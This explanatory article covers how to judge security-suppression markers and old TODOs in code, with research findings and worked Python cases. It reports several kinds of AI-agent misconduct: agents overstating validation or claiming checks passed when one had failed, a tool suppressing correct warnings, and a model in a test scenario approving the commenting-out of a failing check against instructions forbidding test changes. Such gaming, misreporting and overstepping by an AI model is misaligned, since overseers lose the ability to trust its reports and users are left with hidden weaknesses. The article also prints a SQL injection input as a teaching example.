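Researchers who trace comments automatically have the same difficulty. Muse, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *FIXME*, treated a file as renamed if Git's similarity score for the old and new versions was above 70%. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, rechecked 1,983 debt comments that had apparently disappeared from methods in five Java projects. In 292 cases (15%), the comment was still there, and somebody had only moved it, reworded it or renamed the class around it.

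### Checking the issue, the condition and the author

The commit message from March 2023 leads to BILL-212. If that issue were open, with an owner and a comment from last month, the repair would be postponed. If it were open but nobody had touched it since 2023, the repair would probably be forgotten. In the invented history, the operations team closed the issue after installing the certificate. No open task remained to remind anyone to turn the check back on, and nobody did.

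Teams seem to deal with debt in an issue tracker fairly quickly. *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers* (2020) covers two large projects, Hadoop and Camel. Their developers resolved 71.7% of the debt on average, with a median time of 25 hours and a mean of 872 hours, or about 36 days. An issue open for three years would be far outside the usual range for those projects. But some of these issues may describe debt that somebody noticed during related work, which is easier to fix on the spot than an old TODO.

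A missing issue link is poor evidence that a repair has been forgotten, because links are rare. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software*, Melin, Eisty and colleagues (2026) could trace only 74 of 18,953 debt comments through a commit and a pull request to an issue that also admitted debt. A link may indicate importance, though, since Cassee et al. found that open-source developers use bug identifiers to mark high-priority debt.

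Next, a reader can check whether the awaited condition has come true. *Wait For It* gives an example from Camel, in which a developer explains that some copied code can be removed if a certain method stops being `final` (closed to changes by other classes) or if the makers of Spring, a Java framework, fix a particular bug. The comment links to the bug report, so a reader can check both conditions in a few minutes. Few comments are this helpful, and only 5% of the debt comments the researchers classified were mainly about waiting for something.

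For the billing call, the condition is in the commit message. A closed issue suggests that the certificate is in place, but the certificate may have expired since, which the reader can check by calling the server from a test machine with certificate checking turned on. If the call succeeds, the repair is overdue. If it fails, the repair will take more than deleting `verify=False`, and the program may also need to be configured to trust the right company certificate.

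Finally, the reader can check whether whoever wrote the TODO still commits code. Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues examined five projects in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* and found that the person who introduced a debt comment was usually the one who removed it. If whoever wrote the billing TODO left in 2024, the person most likely to make the repair is gone.

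The evidence on whether authors also repair debt sooner is mixed. *The Dangers of Non-Self-Fixed Architecture Technical Debt and Its Impact on Time-to-Fix* (2026) examines flaws in the overall structure of programs. In one category, authors took roughly 600 to 800 days to fix over 80% of the flaws that they repaired themselves, while other people took 2,000 to 3,000 days to fix the same share of the flaws that they repaired. The gap was smaller in the other category. In *Does it matter who pays back Technical Debt?* (2021), the curves showing how quickly the two groups repaired debt almost overlap.

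Part of any such gap may come from how the groups are defined. An author who leaves after a year can only fix things within that year, so any later repair counts as somebody else's. The author's activity is therefore weak evidence about when a repair will happen, but the reader can use it to see whether there is someone to ask.

Judging by these records, somebody postponed fixing the billing call until May 2023, and everybody has since forgotten it. It is still worth searching the tracker for the server's name before reporting this, in case someone opened a second issue for the repair.

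### How long these comments last

A three-and-a-half-year-old TODO is not especially unusual, so its age alone doesn't show that anyone has forgotten it. According to Muse and colleagues, Potdar and Shihab found that developers eventually removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of the debt comments in the projects they studied. (Melin and colleagues give the range as 39.9% to 74.6%.) In the five projects Maldonado and colleagues studied, the range was 40.5% to 90.6%. After Zampetti and colleagues removed duplicates and inconsistencies from the same data, their counts give a range of 31% (Hadoop) to 85% (Log4j).

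Later papers sometimes mix up the medians and means that Maldonado and colleagues reported for how long the comments lasted. Across the five projects, the medians ranged from 18.2 to 172.8 days and the means from 82 to 613.2 days. Muse and colleagues reverse the two, but the original paper's abstract gives the median as about 18 to 172 days. The abstract's version is also more plausible, because a few comments that survive for years raise the mean a lot and barely affect the median.

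Melin and colleagues found lower removal rates in nine scientific programs. Developers had removed an average of 37.8% of the debt comments, ranging from 15.0% in visit to 58.6% in spack. The removed comments had lasted a mean of about 690 days and a median of about 279.

Both times are unweighted averages of figures from nine projects, although two thirds of the removed comments came from one project, Trilinos, where the mean was 521.5 days and the median 166. Weighting each project by its number of removed comments lowers the overall mean to about 544 days. Melin and colleagues conclude that debt lasts longer in scientific software than in other open-source software. However, the weighted mean is within the range of project means that Maldonado and colleagues reported, so the low removal rates support that conclusion better than the times do.

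The times also leave out every comment that is still in the code, which makes debt look shorter-lived than it is. Here is an invented example with five TODOs, written at different times:

| TODO | Age at removal, or age now | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 days | Removed |
| B | 100 days | Still there |
| C | 200 days | Removed |
| D | 400 days | Still there |
| E | 1,000 days | Still there |

The two removed TODOs lasted 125 days on average, but that is a poor description of a group in which three of the five are still there. Statisticians deal with this by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which keeps each surviving comment in the calculation for as long as anyone has observed it. At each age where a removal occurs, one multiplies the surviving share by `1 - d/n`, where `d` is the number removed at that age and `n` is the number still under observation just before it:

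```
50 days:   1 - 1/5          = 80% still there
200 days:  80% × (1 - 1/3)  = 53% still there
```

At 200 days, `n` is 3 because A is gone and B has been observed for only 100 days. More than half of the TODOs last longer than 200 days, and we can't yet tell from the data when fewer than half will remain.

Studies that include surviving comments tend to find long lifetimes. Muse and colleagues did this for debt comments in the database code of 102 Java systems. Half of the comments lasted beyond 1,000 commits, which they convert to about 2.9 years for systems with traditional SQL databases and 2.3 years for the others. They checked each project only once every 500 commits, so they would have missed comments added and removed between checks, which makes the typical lifetime look longer. Their detection tool also made many mistakes, since 105 of the 361 comments they read were not about technical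 debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* reports a median lifetime of 553 days for debt comments in programs built on language models, with 49.1% of comments removed.

Projects differ too much for a general figure to be much use in judging any one of them. In *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021), the half-life of comments admitting design problems was 25.6 days in CNTK and 270 days in PyTorch, both machine-learning toolkits. To judge whether a TODO is old for its project, a reader can compare its age with the ages of twenty others in the same code.

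None of these studies reports a separate lifetime for comments about security, and there may be no published figure. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) comes closest, with separate survival models for bugs, vulnerabilities and poorly structured code. But it tracks faults in the code itself, many of which have no comment beside them. Security comments could easily differ from the rest, since Muse and colleagues found that comments in database code disappeared sooner than other debt comments in the same systems.

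### Comments that vanish without a repair

Most of the removal rates above count a comment as removed when it disappears, whether or not anyone fixed the problem. For *Wait For It*, two researchers read each of 286 commits that had removed a debt comment. Of these, 166 (58%) did not fix what the comment described, and often the comment had been deleted with the code around it. Zampetti and colleagues found that 20% to 50% of debt comments, depending on the project, disappeared because somebody had deleted the whole class or method.

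These two results are not fully independent, because both teams started from Maldonado and colleagues' list of removals. They still change how to read the original figures, in which developers removed 40.5% to 90.6% of a project's comments. If 58% of the removals in every project were not repairs, developers would have resolved only 17% to 38% of the comments.

When a security TODO disappears, it matters whether the code changed too. If a developer deleted the whole billing function, the insecure call is gone, though a replacement may have copied the `verify=False`. If someone deleted only the comment, the weakness remains and the next reader has less information about it. Zampetti and colleagues point out that developers may delete a comment because the temporary solution turned out to be good, or because they have decided to live with the problem, in which case the team loses track of it.

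A reader who finds a bare `nosec` should therefore search the history for a deleted TODO nearby. The `-S` search works for this too, because it lists commits that remove a phrase as well as commits that add it. The commit message probably won't explain the deletion. Zampetti and colleagues found the deletion acknowledged in only 8% of cases, though they first filtered the messages by similarity to the comment's wording, so they may have missed some that used different words.

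### TODOs that outlast the repair

A TODO can also remain after somebody has done the work. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Automating the Removal of Obsolete TODO Comments*, call such comments obsolete. One example, in Google's ClusterFuzz project, was a TODO to remove `include_strategies` after the code was reorganised. A developer removed it, but the comment stayed for over a year. Anyone relying on that comment would have reported the finished work as postponed.

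Gao and colleagues built a tool that looks for obsolete TODOs by comparing each comment with a nearby code change and its commit message. They included the message because the code change alone often doesn't show whether the task is complete. They reported 18 suspected cases to developers, who confirmed and removed 9. The test was small, and the other 9 may also have been obsolete, since developers may not have replied.

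A reader can make the same comparison by hand, reading the commits that changed the code after the TODO appeared. The billing TODO would be obsolete if somebody had turned the certificate check back on. It would then be worth looking for copies of the call elsewhere, because a developer who repaired one may not have known about the others.

### What makes a TODO possible to act on

How easily a reader can do these checks depends on what the author wrote. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?*, classified 2,863 TODOs from 53 popular Java projects and rated 46.9% as low quality. By their criteria, a TODO that asks for a task should state clearly what to do, usually with a verb and an object, and one that only points out a problem should describe what is happening and make clear what needs attention. A bare link to an issue doesn't meet them, because the issue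 may move or disappear. Ten experienced engineers rated a sample of 50 TODOs and agreed with the researchers' labels 75.6% of the time on average.

One of the low-quality examples is "TODO reenable after the upgrade", which is close to the comment on the billing call. It gives a condition but leaves out what to re-enable and which upgrade. The billing TODO specifies its task, so it would probably pass despite the vague "later". Wang and colleagues treat conditions and reasons as welcome extras, but they are what a reader most needs to tell a postponed repair from a forgotten one. A better example from their data includes a person's name and the instruction "enable this check once the default is changed to NULL_STATS_COUNTER", so a reader can look up the default and knows whom to ask.

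Wang and colleagues also followed what happened to the TODOs up to December 2022:

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Developers did the work | 15.7% | 13.2% |
| Average time until they did it | 99 days | 235 days |
| Share of removed TODOs that developers deleted without doing the work | 5.9% | 29.2% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant, so a clearly written TODO is not good evidence that the repair will happen. The other two differences were significant. Clear wording may speed up the work, or small, well-understood tasks may be both easier to describe and quicker to finish.

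The shares in the first row are probably too low, because the researchers could not follow a TODO after someone renamed its file or reworded the comment, and developers had had little time to resolve the newest TODOs. In the third row, even the low-quality figure is well below the 58% from *Wait For It*. The two studies used different projects and methods of finding comments, so the chance that a deleted TODO means a repair is still quite uncertain. When a vague TODO about security has disappeared, the reader has even more reason to check the code it described.

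## Markers written and read by AI coding tools

The commit that added `# nosec` to the billing call has the message "fix lint". A developer may have typed both, or may have asked a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs tools to complete a programming task) to make Bandit pass. The agent could then have added the comment without anyone thinking about certificates. The comment would look the same in both cases, but in the second it would not be evidence that a person chose to leave the certificate check off.

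### An agent that chooses between repair and suppression

*CodeCureAgent* describes a system that makes this choice by itself for SonarQube warnings in Java. It passes warnings one at a time through two sub-agents, one of which classifies each warning as a true or false positive. That sub-agent can read the rule's documentation, open the surrounding code and search for other uses of the same method. Before classifying a warning, it must determine whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a repair is possible without breaking the program.

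The other sub-agent fixes true positives and suppresses false ones, normally with `//NOSONAR` on the flagged line. It is instructed to choose this over the broader `@SuppressWarnings`. The system then builds the project, scans it again and runs the tests, rejecting the change if any step fails.

These checks can catch a bad repair, but they are nearly useless for catching a bad suppression. Suppressing a warning leaves the build and test results unchanged and removes the warning from the scan, whether or not the warning was correct. The system classified 304 of 1,000 warnings as false positives, and 303 of the resulting suppressions passed.

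The researchers checked 291 of the 1,000 results by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the sample:

| The system's verdict | Warnings checked | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive, so repair it | 191 | 186 | 5 |
| False positive, so suppress it | 100 | 81 | 19 |

Almost one in five of the system's suppressions hid a correct warning. The overall accuracy of 91.8% obscures this because the system was much better at recognising real problems than false alarms. Of the 291 warnings, 205 were real, and the system silenced 19 of those 205, or about 9%.

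The rate in ordinary use could differ because the sample gives rare rules as much weight as common ones. A single researcher did the labelling, though the team discussed unclear cases. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. Of the 24 wrong verdicts, 11 contradicted information the model had already retrieved. In another 11, the model had too little information, usually because the rule's documentation was poor.

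Only 31 of the 1,000 warnings concerned security. The paper reports a "plausible fix" for all 12 that SonarQube classed as vulnerabilities, but it also counts a suppression that passes the checks as a plausible fix, so the system may not have repaired all 12.

One suppression from the paper shows how easily a reader could mistake a model's explanation for a developer's:

```java
return compareNewerIsLower(version2, version1); //NOSONAR Intentional param inversion
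```

SonarQube had warned that the arguments looked swapped. The agent searched for uses of this method and its counterpart, and concluded that the swap was deliberate because one comparison is the reverse of the other. That is very likely right, but "Intentional" reads like a statement from whoever wrote the code, when it is a model's inference about what that person meant to do.

In the example, the system also treats a deliberate rule violation as a false positive. Coverity has a separate "Intentional" classification to distinguish the two. An agent that reasoned like the system in the example could suppress the billing call's certificate finding as false because the TODO clearly shows that someone knowingly disabled the check.

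Longer explanations from agents need checking too. *AgentLens* (2026) reports on 32 reviews of agents' work, and in 13 of them the agent had overstated its validation or made claims that nobody could verify. Some agents reported that checks had passed when one had failed, or said that code compiled when they hadn't compiled it. So a reader who finds the comment `# nosec: tested, internal server only` should look for the test.

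### How often agents silence what they could repair

No one appears to have published a figure for how often coding agents suppress a finding instead of fixing it. *CodeCureAgent* doesn't provide one, because its system suppresses only warnings it has classified as false. An agent told only to make the build pass might suppress findings far more freely.

The closest measurement is of markers that skip tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on twenty small programs of roughly 60 to 125 lines, and none added such a marker. That is mildly reassuring, but the result may not hold for an agent facing hundreds of old scanner findings in a large project.

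The missing figure also makes it harder to interpret research on the code that AI tools write. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran code checkers on files before and after 302,579 commits that carried traces of AI assistants, using Semgrep to find security issues. The commits introduced 22,687 security issues, about 1.5 times as many as they fixed. But the researchers counted an issue as fixed when the scanner stopped reporting it, and a `nosemgrep` comment also stops the report unless the scan ignores such comments. The paper's description of the method doesn't mention ignoring them, so some of the "fixed" issues may only have been suppressed.

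Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7% of the issues were still in the latest version of each project. That figure covers all the issues they found, 89.3% of which were matters of code quality, and the paper gives no separate rate for security issues. It also doesn't compare these results with commits by people. One surviving issue was the same as in the billing call, a web request without a timeout. The coding agent Devin added the request to a search tool in December 2024, and it still had no timeout in the latest version the researchers checked.

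### TODOs about code that AI wrote

Agents leave TODOs as well as suppressions. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists a study by Brahmi and colleagues of 525 technical debt comments that coding agents generated. Developers also write TODOs about code they got from an AI tool, and these are often unusually frank.

Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments that mention AI tools. They found 6,540 different ones, of which 96 also contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. After removing 15 that didn't involve AI use or didn't admit any debt, they sorted the remaining 81 by type:

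| Type of debt | Comments | What the developer admits |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 33 | The code works around a problem or needs restructuring |
| Requirement | 17 | The code is unfinished |
| Test | 17 | Nobody has tested the code properly |
| Defect | 11 | The code has a known fault |
| Documentation | 3 | The description may be wrong |

None of these types covers security, but some of the comments could easily be relevant to it. One says that Copilot generated the validators, the code that checks whether input is acceptable, and that they "should be verified". If those validators let hostile input through, the TODO would show that the developer knew nobody had verified them, but not that the developer knew about the vulnerability. Another developer kept a function Copilot had suggested despite having "no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a pattern for matching text). That developer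 knowingly accepted code they didn't understand, which is different from knowingly accepting a weakness.

In 34 of the 81 comments, developers were unsure whether the AI's code was right, and in 22 they blamed it for a problem. In another 19, they said AI helped reduce debt. Test debt made up 21% of the comments, compared with 2% in earlier work by Maldonado and colleagues. The search method may explain part of that difference, since every comment had to contain a tag such as TODO, which suits postponed jobs like testing.

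### Finding out whether a person decided

Git can show whether an AI tool left its name on the commit that added a marker. Some tools add a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that credits a co-author. This command prints the author, message and co-authors of each commit that added or removed a `# nosec` in the billing file:

```
git log -S "# nosec" --format="%h %an <%ae>%n%s%n%(trailers:key=Co-authored-by)" -- billing/invoices.py
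```

Suppose it prints this:

```
4e7a91c Jane Smith <jane@example.com>
fix lint
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The trailer is good evidence that an AI tool contributed to the commit. Liu and colleagues used trailers, along with authors' names, email addresses and bot accounts, to find AI-assisted commits. When they checked a sample by hand, all 99 they could verify were correct. But a trailer applies to the whole commit. Smith may have typed the `nosec` herself and used Claude for something else, or Claude may have added it while she was looking at another file.

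A missing trailer is much weaker evidence, because many tools leave no trace and developers can delete trailers. The type of change usually doesn't reveal an agent's involvement either. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests for server and cloud configuration and did not establish a difference between the types of change made by people and those made by agents not disclosed in the pull request.

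The pull request may show who reviewed the change, but the reviewer wasn't necessarily a person. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71.08% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review. In 57.63% of those, all the reviewers were AI agents. So about 30% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review by at least one person. The share that a person looked at is probably higher, since people can read a change without leaving a comment.

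An AI reviewer's approval can also make a marker look more official than it is. In a test scenario from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a release owner asks Claude Opus 5.5 to approve disabling a test that is blocking a release. The model refuses, so the release owner proposes commenting out only the failing check, with a TODO that points to ticket SQ-212. The model approves this, although its instructions forbid changes to the tests, and the release owner merges the change. Anyone who found the TODO later would see a ticket number and an approved pull request, which normally suggest a considered decision. This was one run of an artificial scenario, and the check was itself faulty, but disabling a security check could leave the same record.

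A person's approval of a pull request is weak evidence that they considered a particular comment in it. Practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) say that agents produce changes faster and in larger pieces than reviewers can meaningfully inspect. In the survey by Jahan and colleagues, 89.8% of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh said they regularly verify AI-generated code. They may well do so, but someone who checks that invoices still arrive could approve a billing call without noticing the `nosec` comment on it.

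A person's review comment on that line would be much better evidence, as would a ticket in which a named person agrees to leave the certificate check off. If the team keeps records of its sessions with the agent, the instructions can also show whether a person made the decision. "Make Bandit pass" leaves the choice to the agent, while "Silence B501 here, the security lead has accepted it" records a human decision, although the reader still has to confirm it with the security lead.

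### How surrounding text changes a model's verdict

AI tools increasingly check code for security faults as well as writing it. If such a tool runs Semgrep with suppressions enabled, suppressed findings never reach the language model. Evron describes a tool, raptor, that turns off Semgrep's suppressions. In a later version, one of raptor's compiler checks also looks for suppression markers and doesn't treat the absence of a compiler warning as proof that the code is safe.

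Ordinary comments can help a model find a fault in code it is shown. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) tested six model configurations on programs that move assets between blockchains. The researchers planted vulnerabilities and compared the models' answers with and without the original comments, leaving the working code unchanged. All six configurations identified the vulnerability more often with the comments. Most of the gain came where a comment hinted at the flaw, and one attack scenario showed no improvement. The researchers point out that a model may name a missing check because a comment describes it, without having worked out from the code that the check is missing.

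A TODO about a missing permission check could help a model in the same way. That is useful to someone looking for the fault, but the model's answer would not independently confirm the TODO, because the model might only be repeating it.

Information about the code can also shift a model's verdict toward or away from "vulnerable" without making it more accurate. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with introductions that varied the stated author, the description of the task, or the reported result of an earlier security check. The main test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples and 435 harmless counterparts.

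The earlier check is the closest parallel to a `nosec` comment, which also indicates that someone has already dealt with the line. Six of the eight models found more of the vulnerabilities when they were told in the introduction that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when they were told it had marked the code safe. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 28 percentage points, or about 122 more vulnerable pieces, but it also flagged about 141 more harmless ones. It had become more likely to flag code, but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from harmless code. GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3 found about 9 percentage points fewer of the vulnerabilities when the code was labeled "vulnerable".

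Naming a principal security engineer as the author, instead of a newly hired junior developer, lowered detection for six models. It raised detection slightly for GPT 5.2 and Claude, though Claude's change wasn't statistically significant. A comment such as "approved by the security lead" might have a similar effect, but Shahriar and colleagues didn't test that.

The wording of the request mattered most. All eight models found more vulnerabilities when the request warned about the damage from missing one than when it stressed the benefit of recognising safe code, with differences of 14 to 36 points. They also found more when asked to identify violations of secure coding guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them. Someone who asks a model to "confirm that this nosec is fine" may therefore get a more reassuring answer than someone who asks what the line does.

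These effects could be smaller for the billing call. The models did poorly to begin with in the tests that varied the author, where only 49% to 55% of the pieces of code they flagged were vulnerable, about what random flagging would achieve. The author's identity also had roughly half as much influence on faults with a recognisable pattern as on faults that require reasoning about the program, and `verify=False` is very easy to recognise. The extra information was in the prompt, not in code comments, so the figures don't directly measure the effect of a `nosec`.

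False reassurances can reverse a model's verdict, although Shahriar and colleagues cite work in which recent models resisted misleading comments inside the code.

### Judging the code before the marker

It is therefore safer to judge the code first and then read the marker to learn what its author intended. With an AI reviewer, this can mean two passes. In the first, the model gets a copy without the suppressions and TODOs and is asked, in neutral terms, what the code does and whether it is safe. For the billing call, it should report that the program accepts any certificate and may wait forever for a reply. In the second, the model gets the original file and commit history and looks for evidence of who knew about the missing check and whether anyone agreed to it.

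Withholding the markers is more dependable than telling the model to disregard them, since Shahriar and colleagues found that such instructions didn't protect the models they tested against false reassurances. There is little reason to think that an agent needs the markers to navigate the code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that removing redundant comments and markers such as `noqa`, `NOSONAR` and TODO hardly changed the amount of text that agents processed. However, that experiment measured effort, not the quality of security judgements.

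The other comments should stay. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), a version of the DeepSeek-Coder model trained on commented code reproduced the developers' exact repair for 12.77% of bugs when its input included the comments, and for 5.09% when it didn't. Reviewers also need explanations of what a function expects in order to understand it.

If the verdict changes in the second pass, when the model can see the comments, the reader should find out why. A TODO may have pointed to a missing check that the model first overlooked, which the reader can confirm in the code. A comment may say that the billing URL points to a test server, which the reader can confirm in the program's settings. But if the only new information is that somebody wrote `nosec`, the reader should keep the first verdict.

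## Weighing the marker and deciding what to raise

A reader who has judged the code on its own, and then read the marker and its history, may find nothing wrong. If the weakness is real, the reader has to decide whether to report it, and how urgently, based on how much harm it could do and whether the people responsible for the code know about it and have accepted it.

### Severity and acceptance

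A marker rarely changes how severe a weakness is, since the program runs the same with or without it. At most, a comment can lead the reader to a fact that lowers the severity, such as a setting that sends the billing call to a test server.

A marker can change the estimate of acceptance much more if it names the person who had the authority to accept the risk or cites a ticket that records the decision.

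The severity of a weakness and the likelihood that it was accepted are worth recording separately. A reader who combines them might rate a severe but apparently approved weakness as "medium", and the manager who would never have approved it may then not look at it. "High severity, probably accepted" shows the manager what to check.

### Estimating the chance that someone accepted the risk

Bayes' rule is a way to revise an estimate given new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The reader multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears when someone has accepted the risk divided by how often it appears when no one has.

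The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Imagine 1,000 real weaknesses with markers beside them, of which 300 are accepted risks. Suppose the marker gives a specific reason and a ticket number for 60% of the accepted risks and 10% of the others, making this evidence six times as likely if the risk is accepted. The reader then opens the ticket and finds somebody closed it as done two years ago, although the code hasn't changed. Suppose this is three times as likely if the risk is not accepted (60% against 20%).

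| What the reader knows | Accepted | Not accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a marker | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| It gives a specific reason and a ticket | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| The ticket was closed two years ago, with the code unchanged | 36 | 42 | 46% |

The same calculation in odds is shorter:

```
0.30 / 0.70  = 0.43   (30%)
0.43 × 6     = 2.57   (72%)
2.57 ÷ 3     = 0.86   (46%)
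```

The reader opened the ticket and found that the team had closed it as done. Teams do that when they think the work is finished, but nobody had done the work on this code. If the team had closed the ticket as "risk accepted" on the same date, it would have been more likely that the insecure choice was deliberate. The reader therefore has to check how the ticket ended as well as when.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both among accepted risks and among the rest, meaning that within each group a specific reason makes a neglected ticket neither more nor less likely. That is doubtful here, since a reader can find a neglected ticket only if the marker names one. The table avoids the problem by counting neglected tickets only among the 250 markers that name a ticket. A reader who estimates the second ratio should likewise ask how often tickets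 named in markers are neglected, not how often tickets in general are.

A more common mistake is counting copied text twice. Suppose a developer gives the reason and the ticket in the commit message, then pastes the same sentence into the comment. Treating these as two pieces of evidence multiplies the odds by 36 and gives 94%. The copy adds no evidence, so the estimate should stay at 72%.

The starting probability matters too, and it has no good source. The published reasons for silencing warnings mostly concern code quality and rarely show whether anyone with authority agreed. With the same evidence, a reader who starts at 10% ends at 18%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 67%. So an AI assistant can tell its user that the comment cites a ticket, which somebody closed two years ago without changing the code, but it shouldn't say there is a 46% chance that the team accepted the risk.

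An issue can be worth raising even when the team has probably already accepted the risk. Suppose a one-line remark takes a developer two minutes to read and answer, and there is a 95% chance that the team has accepted the risk. The remark is then wasted 19 times out of 20, but it is still worth making if it saves more than 40 minutes the other time. A remark about a hole in a payment system would easily save that much, while one about a weak hash that names cache entries probably never would. The decision to speak up should therefore depend mostly on severity, and the chance of acceptance should mainly affect the wording.

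### A weak hash, a payment call and a database query

The first case is a program that keeps finished reports in a cache and uses an MD5 hash to name each entry:

```python
# Cache key only. report_name comes from the fixed list in reports.py.
key = hashlib.md5(report_name.encode()).hexdigest()  # nosec B324
```

B324 is Bandit's test for weak hashes. MD5 is weak because someone who can choose the inputs can construct two with the same hash, and this cache could then return the wrong report. If the names come from a fixed list, no outsider can choose them. The reader can confirm in the calling code that the list is fixed, and should also check that nothing else uses `key`, for example as a secret link to a private report.

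If both checks pass, the finding is a false positive in this setting, and there is no risk for anyone to accept. It has no urgency, and an assistant that is working on something else needn't mention it. If the user has asked for a review of suppressions, one sentence is enough:

> "The MD5 suppression in `reports/cache.py` looks fine, because the hash only names cache entries and its input comes from a fixed list."

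For the second case, suppose the two comments on the billing call were in a live payment client, and the TODO were four years old:

```python
# TODO: re-enable cert check later
requests.post("https://pay.example.com/charges", json=charge, verify=False)  # nosec
```

An attacker between the program and the payment provider could read card details, change the amount, or falsely report that a payment had gone through. The attacker needs a position on the network, so this is harder to exploit than a flaw anyone with a browser can reach, but the possible harm is severe.

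The TODO is evidence against a lasting decision to leave the check off, since its author expected somebody to turn it back on. Its age adds little evidence, because many ordinary TODOs survive for years. The surrounding code and how it is used may have changed in the four years since somebody wrote the comment. The client may have been a prototype then, handling no real money.

The reader should confirm that the live system runs this line, look for a recorded decision, and call the provider's test address with certificate checking turned on. The user and whoever is responsible for payments should hear about it the same day. An assistant shouldn't simply delete `verify=False`, though, because payments would stop if the program couldn't verify the provider's certificate. Maintainers do turn down well-meant fixes for this kind of reason. According to *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated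 Pull Requests* (2026), bugs or broken interfaces accounted for 10.5% of rejections. The assistant could write:

> "The payment client accepts any certificate, so someone on the network could read or change payments. There's a four-year-old TODO to turn certificate checking back on. Has someone decided to leave it off, or should I test the call with it on?"

In the third case, the `nosec` comment gives no reason and the query includes text from a web request:

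```python
name = request.args["customer"]
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")  # nosec
```

If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name, the database treats it as part of the command and returns every customer's invoices. Other inputs might change or delete data, depending on the database and its permissions.

A `nosec` comment with no explanation is weak evidence that anyone accepted the SQL injection risk. Acceptance is even less likely because the flaw is easy to fix, and organisations usually accept risks that are hard to remove. Passing the name to the database separately from the command usually means changing one line. Ordinary names would give the same results as before, and names with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, would no longer cause an error.

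The further check is whether anything restricts the name before it reaches the query. This is a real possibility, since a missed check or constraint explained more than a third of the CodeQL false positives that Sajadi and colleagues reviewed. The reader should also find out who can open the page. If it is public and nothing restricts the name, the assistant should interrupt its current task to report it, and somebody should search the server's logs for signs that an attacker has already used the hole. The assistant could write:

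> "The invoice search puts text from the web request straight into a database query, so a visitor could read every customer's invoices. Someone silenced Bandit's warning there without giving a reason. I can fix it with a one-line change. Shall I do that now?"

If the assistant hasn't yet ruled out an earlier check, it should add that it is still looking.

### How often developers answer that they meant it

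The case for respecting markers rests partly on the cost of needless alarms. The best evidence on this comes from developers' replies to AI reviewers. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments that three AI tools (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) had left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. Developers had not marked 15,652 of these as resolved. The researchers read 470 of the unresolved discussions in which the pull request's author had replied, and sorted them by type of reply:

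| Developer's reply | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but never marked it resolved | 114 |
| Intentional design decision | 112 |
| Incorrect suggestion | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| Needs further discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to an agent or a colleague | 31 |
| Postponed the change | 25 |
| Acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| Already fixed | 12 |
| Not worth acting on | 11 |
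| Unclear | 4 |

In 131 of the 470 discussions (28%), the developer replied that the code was intentional or that its drawbacks were acceptable. One developer answered a comment about a display problem with "this is fine for now" and pointed the tool to a TODO. An AI reviewer that had read the TODO could have omitted the comment, or at least acknowledged that the developer knew about the problem.

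Cynthia and colleagues classed the most active fifth of each project's contributors as core developers. In the sample, core developers defended the code as an intentional decision in 29% of their replies, against 17% for other contributors. (The paper's 72% figure is the share of the 112 "intentional" replies that came from core developers, although one summary in the paper reads as if core developers rejected 72% of comments for this reason.) Other contributors accepted the comment more often, 32% of the time against 19%. Core developers may know about more past decisions, or newcomers may be more willing to do what a reviewer suggests. Either way, an assistant that asks a newcomer whether a weakness is intentional may not learn what the team decided.

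*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern among 31,073 replied-to comments by CodeRabbit, another AI reviewer. Developers rejected 56.3% of them. Of the rejections, 43.3% were because the problem didn't exist, and 23.7% were because the developer had deliberately chosen a less-than-ideal solution, often a temporary workaround or a prototype. The share of deliberate choices rose over the two years of data. The paper concludes that the tool was improving technically but still had trouble recognising what developers intended. In another case, CodeRabbit recommended opening a ticket for an outdated library. The developer replied that a ticket already existed and that they had previously asked the tool to create one for the same problem.

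Neither study is specific to security or records how often the code had a marker beside it, so they don't show how many needless alarms an AI reviewer would avoid by reading markers. Saying "It's intentional" is also an easy way to end a discussion, and neither team could check whether it was true in each case.

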